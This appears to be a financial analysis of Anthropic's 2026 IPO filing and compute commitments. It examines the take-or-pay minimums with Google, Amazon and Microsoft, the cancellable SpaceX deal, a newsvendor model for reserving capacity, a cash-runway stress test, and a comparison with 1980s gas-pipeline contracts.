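SpaceX disclosed the price almost immediately because it was about to list its own shares. According to its filing, quoted in Willison (2026), the fee is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months, and either party can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The total in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) covers the full three years, as does InterCapital's.

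### What the filing added

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, appeared on 26 October. Anthropic amended it three times in November. Its shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The table uses the amended terms of 2 November for the three hyperscalers, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The SpaceX and later TPU terms come from the first filing, as described in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

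| Counterparty | Minimum or maximum | Period | How the contract can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious breach by Google that it fails to repair |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon that it fails to repair |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Serious breach by Microsoft that it fails to repair, or block by block for capacity it has not delivered |
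| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice by either company, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | Estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Unknown, and the amount depends on delivery, deployment and price |

The terms were still changing while investors read them. In the first filing, the minimum under the Google contract was about $114.5 billion, and the Microsoft contract ended in May 2033. A week later, the Google minimum was $6.8 billion higher.

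The filing puts Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft 50% above the $30 billion that the companies announced in November 2025. For Amazon, it confirms the headline spending figure but makes the five gigawatts look much less certain, because Anthropic would need to spend far more than the minimum to use them all. The minimum averages $11 billion a year, which would pay for about 1.3 gigawatts at Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year to own and run a gigawatt. Amazon's own chips may be cheaper than the ones behind that estimate, but they would have to cost about a quarter as much for the minimum to cover all five gigawatts.

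Google's figure is harder to compare with an earlier press report, which said Anthropic would spend $200 billion with Google Cloud over five years. Zinner doesn't call this a mistake, because nobody outside the companies knows whether the $200 billion also included some of the later TPUs.

### When Anthropic can stop paying

According to the filing, all three hyperscaler minimums are due "regardless of actual usage". If Anthropic uses less than its Google or Amazon minimum, it makes a shortfall payment, called a "true-up" in the filing. Some adjustments and exceptions apply, and Anthropic has not made them all public.

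The published summaries don't make clear whether the companies compare Anthropic's spending with the minimum every year or only once, at the end. A yearly comparison would require Anthropic to pay for any shortfall straight away, whereas a single comparison at the end would let it spend less in 2028 and catch up in 2031 without paying for anything it didn't use.

An "uncured material breach" is a narrow ground for ending a contract. The supplier must fail at something important to the contract, and contracts of this kind normally let the customer leave only if the supplier doesn't fix the problem within a set period. A cooling failure like the one that shut buildings at Abilene for several days would probably not be enough, because the operator repaired it. Nor could Anthropic leave because it had lost customers or because another cloud had become cheaper.

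The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. If the undelivered blocks made up a fifth of the contract by value, Anthropic could remove about $9 billion from the minimum and would still owe about $36 billion. This right could easily matter, since Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the capacity it rents from other companies would arrive late. But capacity tends to arrive late when it is scarce, and a developer would then usually rather wait than cancel.

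A minimum spending commitment is less rigid than a promise to rent particular chips for ten years. If Anthropic can spend its Amazon money on whatever Amazon sells at the time, it will not have to use 2026 chips in 2035. The FTC found that earlier contracts of this kind generally let developers choose among cloud services. The delivery blocks suggest that Microsoft's contract ties the money more closely to specific equipment.

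### The contract that either company can end

SpaceX soon became Anthropic's most expensive supplier per month. The two companies signed further agreements between May and October, and Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which it expected in December 2026. That is $37.2 billion a year, more than its average yearly minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined.

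Anthropic pays extra for the flexibility of short-term commitments. In the third quarter of 2026, it used $5.0 billion of computing under them, about half its compute and infrastructure bill, and told investors that this cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long contracts. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX's largest customer paid it $5.03 billion in the same quarter, and that Bloomberg had identified that customer as Anthropic.

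Musk wrote in June that the short term of Anthropic's deal with SpaceX was "our request, not theirs", because he thought SpaceX might need the computers back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. He also said that the deal might end, or continue at a higher, lower or unchanged price.

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX became slightly harder to exit over the summer. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in June SpaceX cited the 90-day exit when it explained to the US securities regulator why it had not published the agreements. By October the agreements had initial periods during which neither side could cancel. Either company can give notice on one agreement from January 2027, ending it by early April, and on the other from March, ending it around the end of May.

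Anthropic says it plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open. Cape Fear Advisors sees a risk that SpaceX could leave in the spring of 2027 before the replacement capacity is ready, because much of it depends on buildings and loans that other companies still have to arrange. If SpaceX withdrew all its capacity in April and May, Anthropic would lose computing that costs more each month than all three hyperscaler minimums.

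### If Anthropic needed 30% less in 2028

A simplified example shows how the two kinds of contract differ when Anthropic needs less computing than it planned. Suppose each hyperscaler's minimum is spread evenly over the life of its contract. The 2028 minimums would then be $16.5 billion for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft, or $34.2 billion together. Suppose also that SpaceX is still supplying its full $37.2 billion a year under two agreements of equal size, and that Anthropic had planned to use exactly the $71.4 billion of computing it was paying for. On 1 January 2028, it learns that it will need only $50.0 billion that year, 30% less than planned.

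| What Anthropic does | Three hyperscalers | SpaceX | Other rental | Total bill | Paid for unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses every supplier 30% less and keeps all the contracts | $34.2 billion | $37.2 billion | None | $71.4 billion | $21.4 billion |
| Gives notice on one SpaceX agreement and moves work to the hyperscalers | $34.2 billion | $23.3 billion | None | $57.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
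| Gives notice on both and rents what it lacks at the same price | $34.2 billion | $9.3 billion | $11.8 billion | $55.3 billion | $5.4 billion |

In the first row, Anthropic pays the hyperscalers $10.3 billion for compute it doesn't use. In the second, it pays the same amount but uses all of that compute, because it has moved work from SpaceX to the hyperscalers. A developer with one cancellable contract can therefore avoid shortfall payments on several contracts it can't cancel, as long as its models run on the other suppliers' chips.

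That protection disappears if Anthropic carries out its plan to replace SpaceX. Suppose it had replaced the SpaceX capacity with long contracts that were 20% cheaper but gave it no right to leave. Its bill in the bad year would be $64.0 billion, $6.5 billion more than if it had ended one SpaceX agreement. In a normal year it would save $7.4 billion. At these invented prices, the long contracts are better unless a fall of this size is more likely than not.

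The case is harsher than reality in two ways. First, a minimum adds no cost unless spending falls below it. If Anthropic had planned to spend $49 billion with the hyperscalers in 2028, it could cut that by 30% and still just meet the $34.2 billion minimum.

Second, serving customers accounts for only part of Anthropic's compute use. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. At that ratio, a 30% fall in customers' use would reduce Anthropic's total need by less than 10%. Its researchers could also use the spare capacity, so the money would not be wholly wasted, but Anthropic would still have to pay for that capacity with fewer paying customers.

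### What the $900.9 billion consists of

Anthropic's first public filing left the total for its compute commitments blank. The 2 November amendment put it at $895.4 billion, and the 10 November amendment raised it to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The hyperscaler minimums make up about 31% of this. Most of the rest is for other computing and the associated buildings and power.

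| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | About $30 billion |

The last two rows come from subtracting the filing's figures of $70.7 billion for the first year and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The first year's payments are slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace, and the period of heaviest payments starts after that. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, meanwhile, can leave at any time.

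By Epoch AI's estimate, $117 billion a year would cover the cost of nearly 14 gigawatts. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint*, Anthropic reportedly had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and planned to reach 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. The planned capacity is close to what the payments would cover, so the total looks like the price of capacity that Anthropic expects to use.

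Anthropic might never owe a large part of the $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of it belonged to arrangements that someone could already cancel, or that would start only if a supplier obtained financing, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a neocloud, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Nscale, another neocloud, has promised its "best efforts" to find financing, and AMD's deal depends on price and financing terms. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027.

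The total may leave out most of the SpaceX contract. The 2 November amendment gave $69.8 billion for the first year. Cape Fear Advisors put that year's payments under longer-term contracts at about $45.8 billion. Subtracting that and the $4.3 billion leaves $19.7 billion. SpaceX would charge roughly $20 billion between October 2026 and the earliest dates on which Anthropic could leave. If that explains the remainder, Anthropic counted only the payments it could not avoid, and staying until the SpaceX contract ends would add about $95 billion to the total.

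It is also unclear whether the $900.9 billion includes the estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of later TPUs, which Anthropic left out of its main table of obligations.

Because the first filing had no total, reporters worked out their own.

| Press total | Reported by | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | The Information | Compute deals signed over 11 months |
| $530 billion | Parekh, citing The Information | Data center leasing deals before the filing |
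| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of commitments plus the later TPUs |
| $800 billion | Downing | Contracts for TPUs and graphics chips |

The first two came out before the filing, so they relied on what reporters could learn about individual deals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds the low and high estimates for the later TPUs to $417 billion of other commitments, which it describes as a deal that Anthropic signed on 31 December 2025. If the filing's year-end figures are right, that date must be wrong, because purchase commitments and unstarted leases totaled only about $105 billion then.

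The $800 billion figure is closer to the official total. The first filing listed $265.6 billion of purchase commitments, $321.4 billion of unstarted leases and about $245 billion of minimum obligations added after June, for a total of about $832 billion. Global Data Center Hub warns that these amounts overlap, so allowing for the overlap could easily give a figure near $800 billion. The press totals are poor guides to what Anthropic would owe if it needed less computing, and so is the official total, because it mixes fixed and conditional payments.

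### Buildings first, chips later

Anthropic is also arranging data centers of its own under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, though it will own little of them. Partners find the land and power and construct and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips inside. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about a twentieth of its compute bill. Fluidstack is one partner, and the first site opened in 2026. Others are reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

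The filing describes the aim as securing buildings early "while deferring larger accelerator investments", meaning spending on AI chips. A large site can take three years or more to build, but Anthropic generally arranges computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs $44 billion, of which chips and other hardware account for about $30 billion. A developer that reserves only the building therefore commits to less than a third of the cost and can wait a year or two before deciding on the rest. It also avoids one of the problems at Abilene, because it can choose newer chips than it could have ordered at the start.

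Anthropic has already made many of those later decisions. Forlini puts the rent on Anthropic's leased equipment at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and will provide up to $42 billion in financing to help pay the rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

The power contracts last much longer. Some run for 20 years and require Anthropic to pay an amount that rises each year, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center company's power purchases and publicly promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause.

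The chip leases run for five years and the power contracts for 20. Joskow's work on coal would predict this difference, because a power plant next to a data center is much harder to repurpose than a rack of chips. Global Data Center Hub argues that if Anthropic stopped paying, a lender could recover something from the chips but nothing from a gas plant built for Anthropic's data centers. The claim about gas plants is probably right only for those that can't sell power to the grid.

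Some of the planned sites will burn natural gas, and Anthropic must pay for the fuel, with no cap on the cost. If the price of gas rose by $3 per million British thermal units, about as much as it has often cost in the United States, a one-gigawatt plant running all year would cost roughly $200 million more to fuel. That increase is only about 2% of the yearly cost of a gigawatt of computing equipment. The length of the contract is a bigger risk, because a developer that commits to a site for 20 years is betting that it will want to fill the building with new chips three more times.

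Anthropic expects these sites to provide a growing share of its computing and to cost less in the long run. They would also make it less dependent on competitors. The filing warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about Anthropic's business from its orders. Hood's account of how Microsoft allocates new chips suggests the first concern is reasonable, and the FTC found evidence for the second.

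### Why Anthropic runs on several kinds of chip

For years Anthropic used three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's graphics chips. It now also lists AMD's. Using several kinds is expensive because each needs its own software. According to Forlini, Anthropic told investors that it took "years of significant investment" to build the system that decides which work runs on which chip.

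One reason to bear that cost is that a developer that can use any of the four can buy from whichever supplier has chips to spare. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more than it could provide. When it ran short in the spring of 2026, it could rent SpaceX's Nvidia systems within weeks, whereas a developer whose models ran only on TPUs would have had to wait for more of them.

Anthropic can also save money by sending each job to the hardware that does it most cheaply, since a chip that is good value for training may be poor value for answering short questions. It can do this with capacity it has already paid for, too. In the 2028 case, for example, it can move work off SpaceX's computers.

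The third reason, bargaining power, is weaker than it was before Anthropic signed these contracts. In 2024 Anthropic could tell Amazon it would move its next model to Google. It can still move its next model, but it will owe Amazon at least $110.0 billion by 2036 either way. Its choice of chips now gives it leverage mainly over spending above the contract minimums, which is most of the spending it would need to reach 15 gigawatts.

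## How much capacity to reserve when demand is uncertain

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, plans the company's computing capacity around a revenue forecast that he expects to beat about nine times out of ten. He discussed the problem in the New York Times DealBook Summit interview *Anthropic Chief Executive Has A.I. Bubble 'Concerns'* (3 December 2025). Data centers take one to two years to build, so Anthropic had to decide in late 2025 how much capacity it would want in 2027. It would lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little, and could go bankrupt if it ordered more than its revenue could pay for. Amodei called this a "real dilemma", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025).

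Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years and would end 2025 between $8 billion and $10 billion, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* (2025). Amodei did not know whether the next year's figure would be $20 billion or $50 billion. These figures are probably annualized, because Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2025 was only $4.6 billion. Because of this uncertainty, EconoTimes reports, he plans for a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, a level that he thinks demand has only about a 10% chance of falling below.

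In February 2026 Amodei gave a more extreme example (Fortune, 2026). If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it could pass $1 trillion by the time new data centers were ready, and the company could in theory commit about that much to computing. But if revenue then came to "even $800 billion", he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

That example assumes a developer would commit everything it expected to earn. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, it would need about $480 billion of computing to earn $1 trillion, and revenue of $800 billion would easily cover the bill. Computing alone would cost more than Anthropic earned only if revenue were less than half the forecast. But that would happen in a single year if Anthropic forecast tenfold growth and grew fourfold.

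Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei* discusses whether Anthropic is buying too little computing capacity, given that Amodei expects AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. One argument for caution is that a technology can work long before it earns much. Amodei pointed out that COVID-19 vaccines took about a year and a half to reach people widely after scientists developed them.

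Growth in 2026 was at or above the top of Amodei's range. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months, and another quarter like the third would bring the year to about $50 billion. Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that annualized revenue reached $80 billion by the end of October. Anthropic ran short of computing capacity and had to rent from SpaceX at short notice. A company that reserves for the 10th percentile should expect to run short nine times out of ten, so this shortage doesn't prove that the planning rule was wrong. Whether the rule is sensible depends on how much a shortage costs compared with a surplus.

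### The rule that maximizes expected profit

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose a developer reserves Q units of computing before it knows demand, D. Each reserved unit costs c, used or not, and each unit the developer uses earns p in revenue. It can use only the smaller of Q and D.

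*Profit = p × min(D, Q) − c × Q*

Now consider reserving one more unit. The unit certainly costs c, and it brings in p only if demand turns out to be higher than Q. If F(Q) is the chance that demand falls below Q, the extra unit adds p × (1 − F(Q)) − c to expected profit. The developer should keep adding units while this is positive. Each addition makes it more likely that the next unit will stand idle, so the gain shrinks until it reaches zero, which happens when

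*F(Q) = (p − c) / p*

If a unit costs $1 and brings in $2, the right-hand side is one half, so the developer should reserve the amount that demand is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

To calculate how much to reserve, the developer needs a forecast with a range. A lognormal distribution suits a company whose growth compounds, because it makes demand as likely to be at least double the median as at most half of it. If the median is 100 and the 10th percentile is 40, the 90th percentile is 250. The best reserve is then 100 × e^(0.715z), where z is the point on a standard normal curve with probability (p − c)/p below it. If p is $1.50, that probability is one third, z is −0.43 and the reserve is 73.

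| Revenue per unit, if a unit costs $1 | Chance that demand falls below the best reserve | Best reserve |
|---|---|---|
| $1.11 | 10% | 40 |
| $1.50 | 33% | 73 |
| $2.00 | 50% | 100 |
| $4.00 | 75% | 162 |

Amodei's rule corresponds to the top row. Planning for the 10th percentile of demand maximizes expected profit only if each dollar of computing brings in about $1.11. At $2.00, planning that cautiously gives up a lot of expected profit.

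| Reserve, at $2.00 per unit | Profit if demand is 40 | Profit if demand is 100 | Profit if demand is 250 | Expected profit | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 38 | 1% |
| 70 | 10 | 70 | 70 | 56 | 7% |
| 100 | −20 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 17% |
| 150 | −70 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 34% |

A developer that reserves 100 loses 20 if demand is only 40. If it reserves 40 and demand is 100, it makes a profit of 40 but misses out on another 60. Reserving 70 instead of 100 lowers expected profit by only about 9% and cuts the chance of a loss from 17% to 7%, while reserving 40 lowers expected profit by 38%.

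A shortage may also cost the developer more than that year's missed sales, because customers who leave may not come back. Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs another $1 in later profits. The target probability then rises from one half to two thirds, and the best reserve rises from 100 to 136. Amodei's worry about losing customers to competitors is therefore a reason to reserve more, and only the other half of his dilemma, the risk of reserving too much, can justify planning for the 10th percentile.

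### Why cash matters, and the right to back out

The rule gives a loss of 20 the same weight as a gain of 20. But a loss can also bankrupt a developer with little cash, which would then lose all its later profits. Suppose the developer earns $2.00 per unit and will accept at most a 5% chance of running out of money. In the example, demand has a 5% chance of falling below 31 units, and selling 31 units would bring in about $62. With no spare cash, the developer can therefore reserve only 62 units.

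Every dollar of cash lets the company reserve one more unit, so with $20 it can reserve 82 units, and with about $38 it can reserve the 100 that maximize expected profit. New money from shareholders can therefore justify a larger reserve even if the demand forecast hasn't changed.

If the developer has no spare cash and will accept only a 1% chance of running out, the capacity it reserves drops to 38, very close to the 10th percentile. Amodei's rule makes sense for a company with little spare cash, or one whose leaders think bankruptcy is far worse than slower growth.

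The right to resell or cancel unused capacity has the opposite effect, because it reduces the cost of a surplus. If the developer recovers s for each idle unit, the target becomes (p − c)/(p − s). Recovering 50 cents on the dollar raises the best reserve from 100 to 136. A right to cancel idle capacity and save half its cost would raise it by the same amount.

Relying on resale is risky, however, because demand for AI could fall for every developer at once, and they would all be trying to sell their surplus capacity at the same time. If the developer reserves 136 and demand is only 40, it loses 8 if it can resell the surplus at 50 cents and 56 if it can't resell any.

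The option to rent more capacity at short notice reduces how much the developer should reserve. If it can always rent what it lacks for $1.50 a unit, a shortage costs it only the extra 50 cents a unit, and it should reserve 73 units in advance instead of 100. The smaller reservation makes sense only if extra capacity is available to rent, and in the spring of 2026 it often was not.

The example also covers a single period, while real contracts last for years. If demand doubles every year, a developer that reserves 50% too much will need all of it seven months later. Fast growth makes surpluses temporary, which is a good reason to reserve more than the one-period rule suggests. But if a surplus appears because growth has stopped, the developer may never need the extra capacity and could go bankrupt paying for it.

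### What a dollar of computing earns Anthropic

The rule is harder to apply because press accounts of Anthropic's computing costs differ. For the first half of 2026, Kahn reports $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research computing, a total of $12.1 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the filing's line for all compute and infrastructure as $8.945 billion.

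The lower figure, $8.945 billion, is correct because it equals the $18.808 billion Anthropic later reported for the first nine months minus the $9.863 billion it reported for the third quarter. The $9.7 billion can't be research computing alone, because it is more than the whole computing bill. It is probably everything Anthropic spent on research and development, including salaries.

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives second-quarter computing costs of $5.6 billion, which leaves about $3.4 billion for the first quarter. The last row below applies each quarter's ratio to the example above, where median demand is 100.

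| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Best reserve in the example | 67 | 104 | 86 |

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. Applying the rule to that ratio would have meant reserving nothing, which would have been a terrible decision. A developer has to use the ratio it expects to have when the capacity becomes available, which is almost as hard to forecast as demand. Falling AI prices could lower the ratio even if customers use more computing.

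The best reserve also depends on which computing the ratio includes. The 85% margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* matches the share of first-half revenue left after the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers. Revenue was $6.80 for each dollar of that cost, which would put the best reserve in the example at 212. This higher ratio is more relevant when Anthropic lacks the capacity to serve waiting customers. But the models customers pay for exist only because of the research, so the ratio for the whole computing bill is a better guide to what Anthropic can afford.

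Even that ratio is too generous, since Anthropic must also pay its staff and cover other costs. *Anthropic* makes the related point that revenue divided by computing costs isn't a gross margin.

### What the shortage of 2026 cost

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

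Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the shortage did not by itself cause the loss. A better measure of the shortage's effect is the adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges and share-based pay. It fell from 19% to 15%, according to Sacra. That drop equals about $700 million on third-quarter revenue. Some of it must have had causes other than the shortage, because Anthropic estimates that price cuts alone lowered its revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter to the third.

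Renting the extra computing was probably still the right decision, because without it Anthropic would have had to turn customers away or cut its research sharply. Long contracts signed a year or two earlier would have been cheaper in 2026, but Anthropic would have had to pay for them even if its revenue had reached only $20 billion.

### Customers who can leave

About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue of $16.28 billion came from usage fees, and many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, a little more than it spent on computing in the first half. By the end of September this had risen to $13.8 billion, less than eleven weeks of revenue at the third-quarter pace.

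Anthropic is trying to narrow this gap by offering lower prices to customers that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending, according to Kahn. These are in effect Anthropic's own take-or-pay contracts. They make demand more certain, but the discount lowers revenue per unit of computing. The discount also appeals most to customers that already expect to use a lot, so the contracts may not protect Anthropic much against the customers most likely to leave.

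The five largest customers brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none accounted for more than 10%. Existing customers raised their spending about ninefold in a year. Their contracts are flexible, so this spending can also fall quickly, especially since large customers often use OpenAI's models too and can move work to them.

Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) note in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They object that Anthropic doesn't say how much it earns through each cloud or pays each provider. Their complaint is reasonable because, without those figures, an investor can't tell how much losing one marketplace would reduce Anthropic's ability to pay that same company for computing.

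### How long the listing money would last

Anthropic's November 2026 listing was the largest ever, ahead of SpaceX's, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). Buyers paid $81.3 billion for 980 million shares at $83 each, of which Anthropic received about $79.4 billion before fees and existing shareholders who sold shares received the rest (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments*, 2026).

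The company already had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so the listing brought the total to about $211 billion. It planned to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, if the listing went ahead and other conditions were met.

Anthropic had so far spent little of the money it raised on computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Its operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026. The money is for future payments of $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and about $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030.

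A rough stress test of how long Anthropic could last assumes that it makes all those payments and that they cover all its computing. The test also assumes that Anthropic's other costs stay at the third quarter's adjusted level, about $18 billion a year, and that it raises no more money. It excludes the private sale.

| | Revenue stays at the third-quarter pace, $67.8 billion a year | Revenue falls by half, to $33.9 billion a year |
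|---|---|---|
| Cash used in the year to September 2027 | $21 billion | $55 billion |
| Cash used per year after that | $68 billion | $101 billion |
| When $211 billion runs out | Mid-2030 | Spring 2029 |

Anthropic could therefore survive for more than three years without any growth, and for about two and a half if it lost half its revenue at once. It would probably last longer, because it could cancel some contracts and might never owe some of the conditional payments. But a company in that position would find it very hard to raise more money and would have to act long before its cash ran out.

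These results suggest that bankruptcy would result from a long slump rather than one bad forecast. A company with so much cash has less reason to plan for the 10th percentile than Anthropic had in December 2025. Anthropic's commitments have grown more than eightfold since the end of that year, but either higher demand forecasts or a greater willingness to take risks could explain the growth.

Anthropic has not published its forecasts, so outsiders can't check whether it still follows Amodei's rule, but they can work out how much revenue its contracts require. To spend $117 billion a year on computing and still earn $1.72 in revenue for each dollar spent on it, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year in revenue, three times its third-quarter pace. Tripling revenue would be slow growth by Anthropic's standards but a very optimistic plan for almost any other company.

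### When gas pipelines bought too much

US gas pipelines in the 1980s had the problem that Amodei fears. They bought gas from producers and resold it to local utilities and factories. When market conditions changed, their take-or-pay contracts left them owing huge sums for gas at prices they could no longer charge their customers, as Judge Williams explains in *Texas Eastern Transmission Corporation*.

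Regulatory changes made the pipelines' position worse. The US government lifted price controls on some gas in January 1985. That October, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 436, which set new rules for transporting gas as part of a wider restructuring of the industry (Griggs 1986, *Restructuring the Natural Gas Industry*). Customers could increasingly buy gas from someone else and pay the pipeline only to carry it.

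As a result, Sunoco and other customers of the pipeline company Transco gave up their agreements to buy its gas. Transco still owed the producers it had agreed to buy gas from for those customers, according to the D.C. Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court.

Interstate pipelines faced take-or-pay obligations of $6.78 billion by May 1987, according to Ross, Marsh & Foster's *The Natural Gas Industry* (1987). A forecast that August put the liabilities at $11.7 billion by the end of the year. By March 1989 the pipelines' outstanding exposure was $2.7 billion, and further settlements reduced it over the next six months. Oil & Gas Journal's *Settlements Reduce Take or Pay Exposure* reports that 19 of the 24 pipelines in an industry survey still had some exposure, and 14 had added to theirs.

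The pipelines and producers resolved many of these disputes by renegotiating, according to the US Energy Department paper *Resolving take-or-pay liabilities*. A pipeline could pay a producer to end a contract (a buyout) or to accept easier terms (a buydown). Transco settled with most of its producers. The fall in exposure doesn't show how much the pipelines paid, because a producer might accept less than the contract promised in return for immediate payment.

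Pipelines could also pass some of the cost on to their customers, though FERC and the courts argued for years about how. An appeals court overturned Order 436 in 1987, partly because FERC had done too little about take-or-pay, and FERC brought the rules back that August in Order 500. FERC then let pipelines charge current customers based on how much each had cut its purchases in the past. In another ruling, an appeals court rejected this method because it changed the price of past sales, as the Justice Department (1989) describes in a Supreme Court brief. A federal rule (eCFR) lets pipelines recover settlement costs through fixed and volume-based charges, but if someone challenges the costs, pipelines must show that they were prudent.

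AI developers have no such protection. If Anthropic added a surcharge to pay for idle data centers, its customers could switch to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic's shareholders would bear the loss first, followed by its suppliers and lenders. A pipeline that paid for gas it didn't take could also often take it later, because the gas was still in the ground, whereas a developer can't recover unused computing time.

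In other ways, Anthropic is better placed than the pipelines were. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic and earn money from selling its models, so they would lose more than its compute payments if it failed. This gives them a stronger reason to renegotiate than most gas producers had.

The comparison also depends on why demand falls. If Anthropic loses customers to OpenAI, then OpenAI will need more compute and might take over some of Anthropic's. If customers want less AI from every company, Anthropic would be trying to get rid of capacity at the same time as its competitors, much as the pipelines all had gas they could not sell.

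## 2026, how the suppliers carry the risk

If a developer stops paying, the loss passes to the companies that built data centers for it, and then to their landlords and lenders. Microsoft and Oracle each had more than $660 billion of contracted future revenue in autumn 2026, and OpenAI probably owed more than a third of each total. Microsoft could absorb an OpenAI default through its other business, but Oracle would need new tenants or lenders willing to wait for repayment. Chip companies have also taken on risk, above all Broadcom, which agreed to back about $73.5 billion of debt for Anthropic's chips.

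### Two backlogs of more than $660 billion

The table shows remaining performance obligation at the end of each quarter. The figures come from Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* and *FY27 Q1* and from Oracle's quarterly announcements, the latest of which is Oracle (2026). Oracle's quarters end a month before Microsoft's.

| Quarter ending | Microsoft | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| August or September 2025 | $392 billion | $455 billion |
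| November or December 2025 | $625 billion | $523 billion |
| February or March 2026 | $627 billion | $553 billion |
| May or June 2026 | $678 billion | $638 billion |
| August or September 2026 | $677 billion | $664 billion |

A few contracts account for most of the growth in backlog. Microsoft's backlog rose by $233 billion in the quarter when it booked OpenAI's $250 billion commitment and Anthropic's first $30 billion. Oracle's was about $138 billion in May 2025 and rose by $317 billion in the next three months, when it signed its $300 billion contract with OpenAI.

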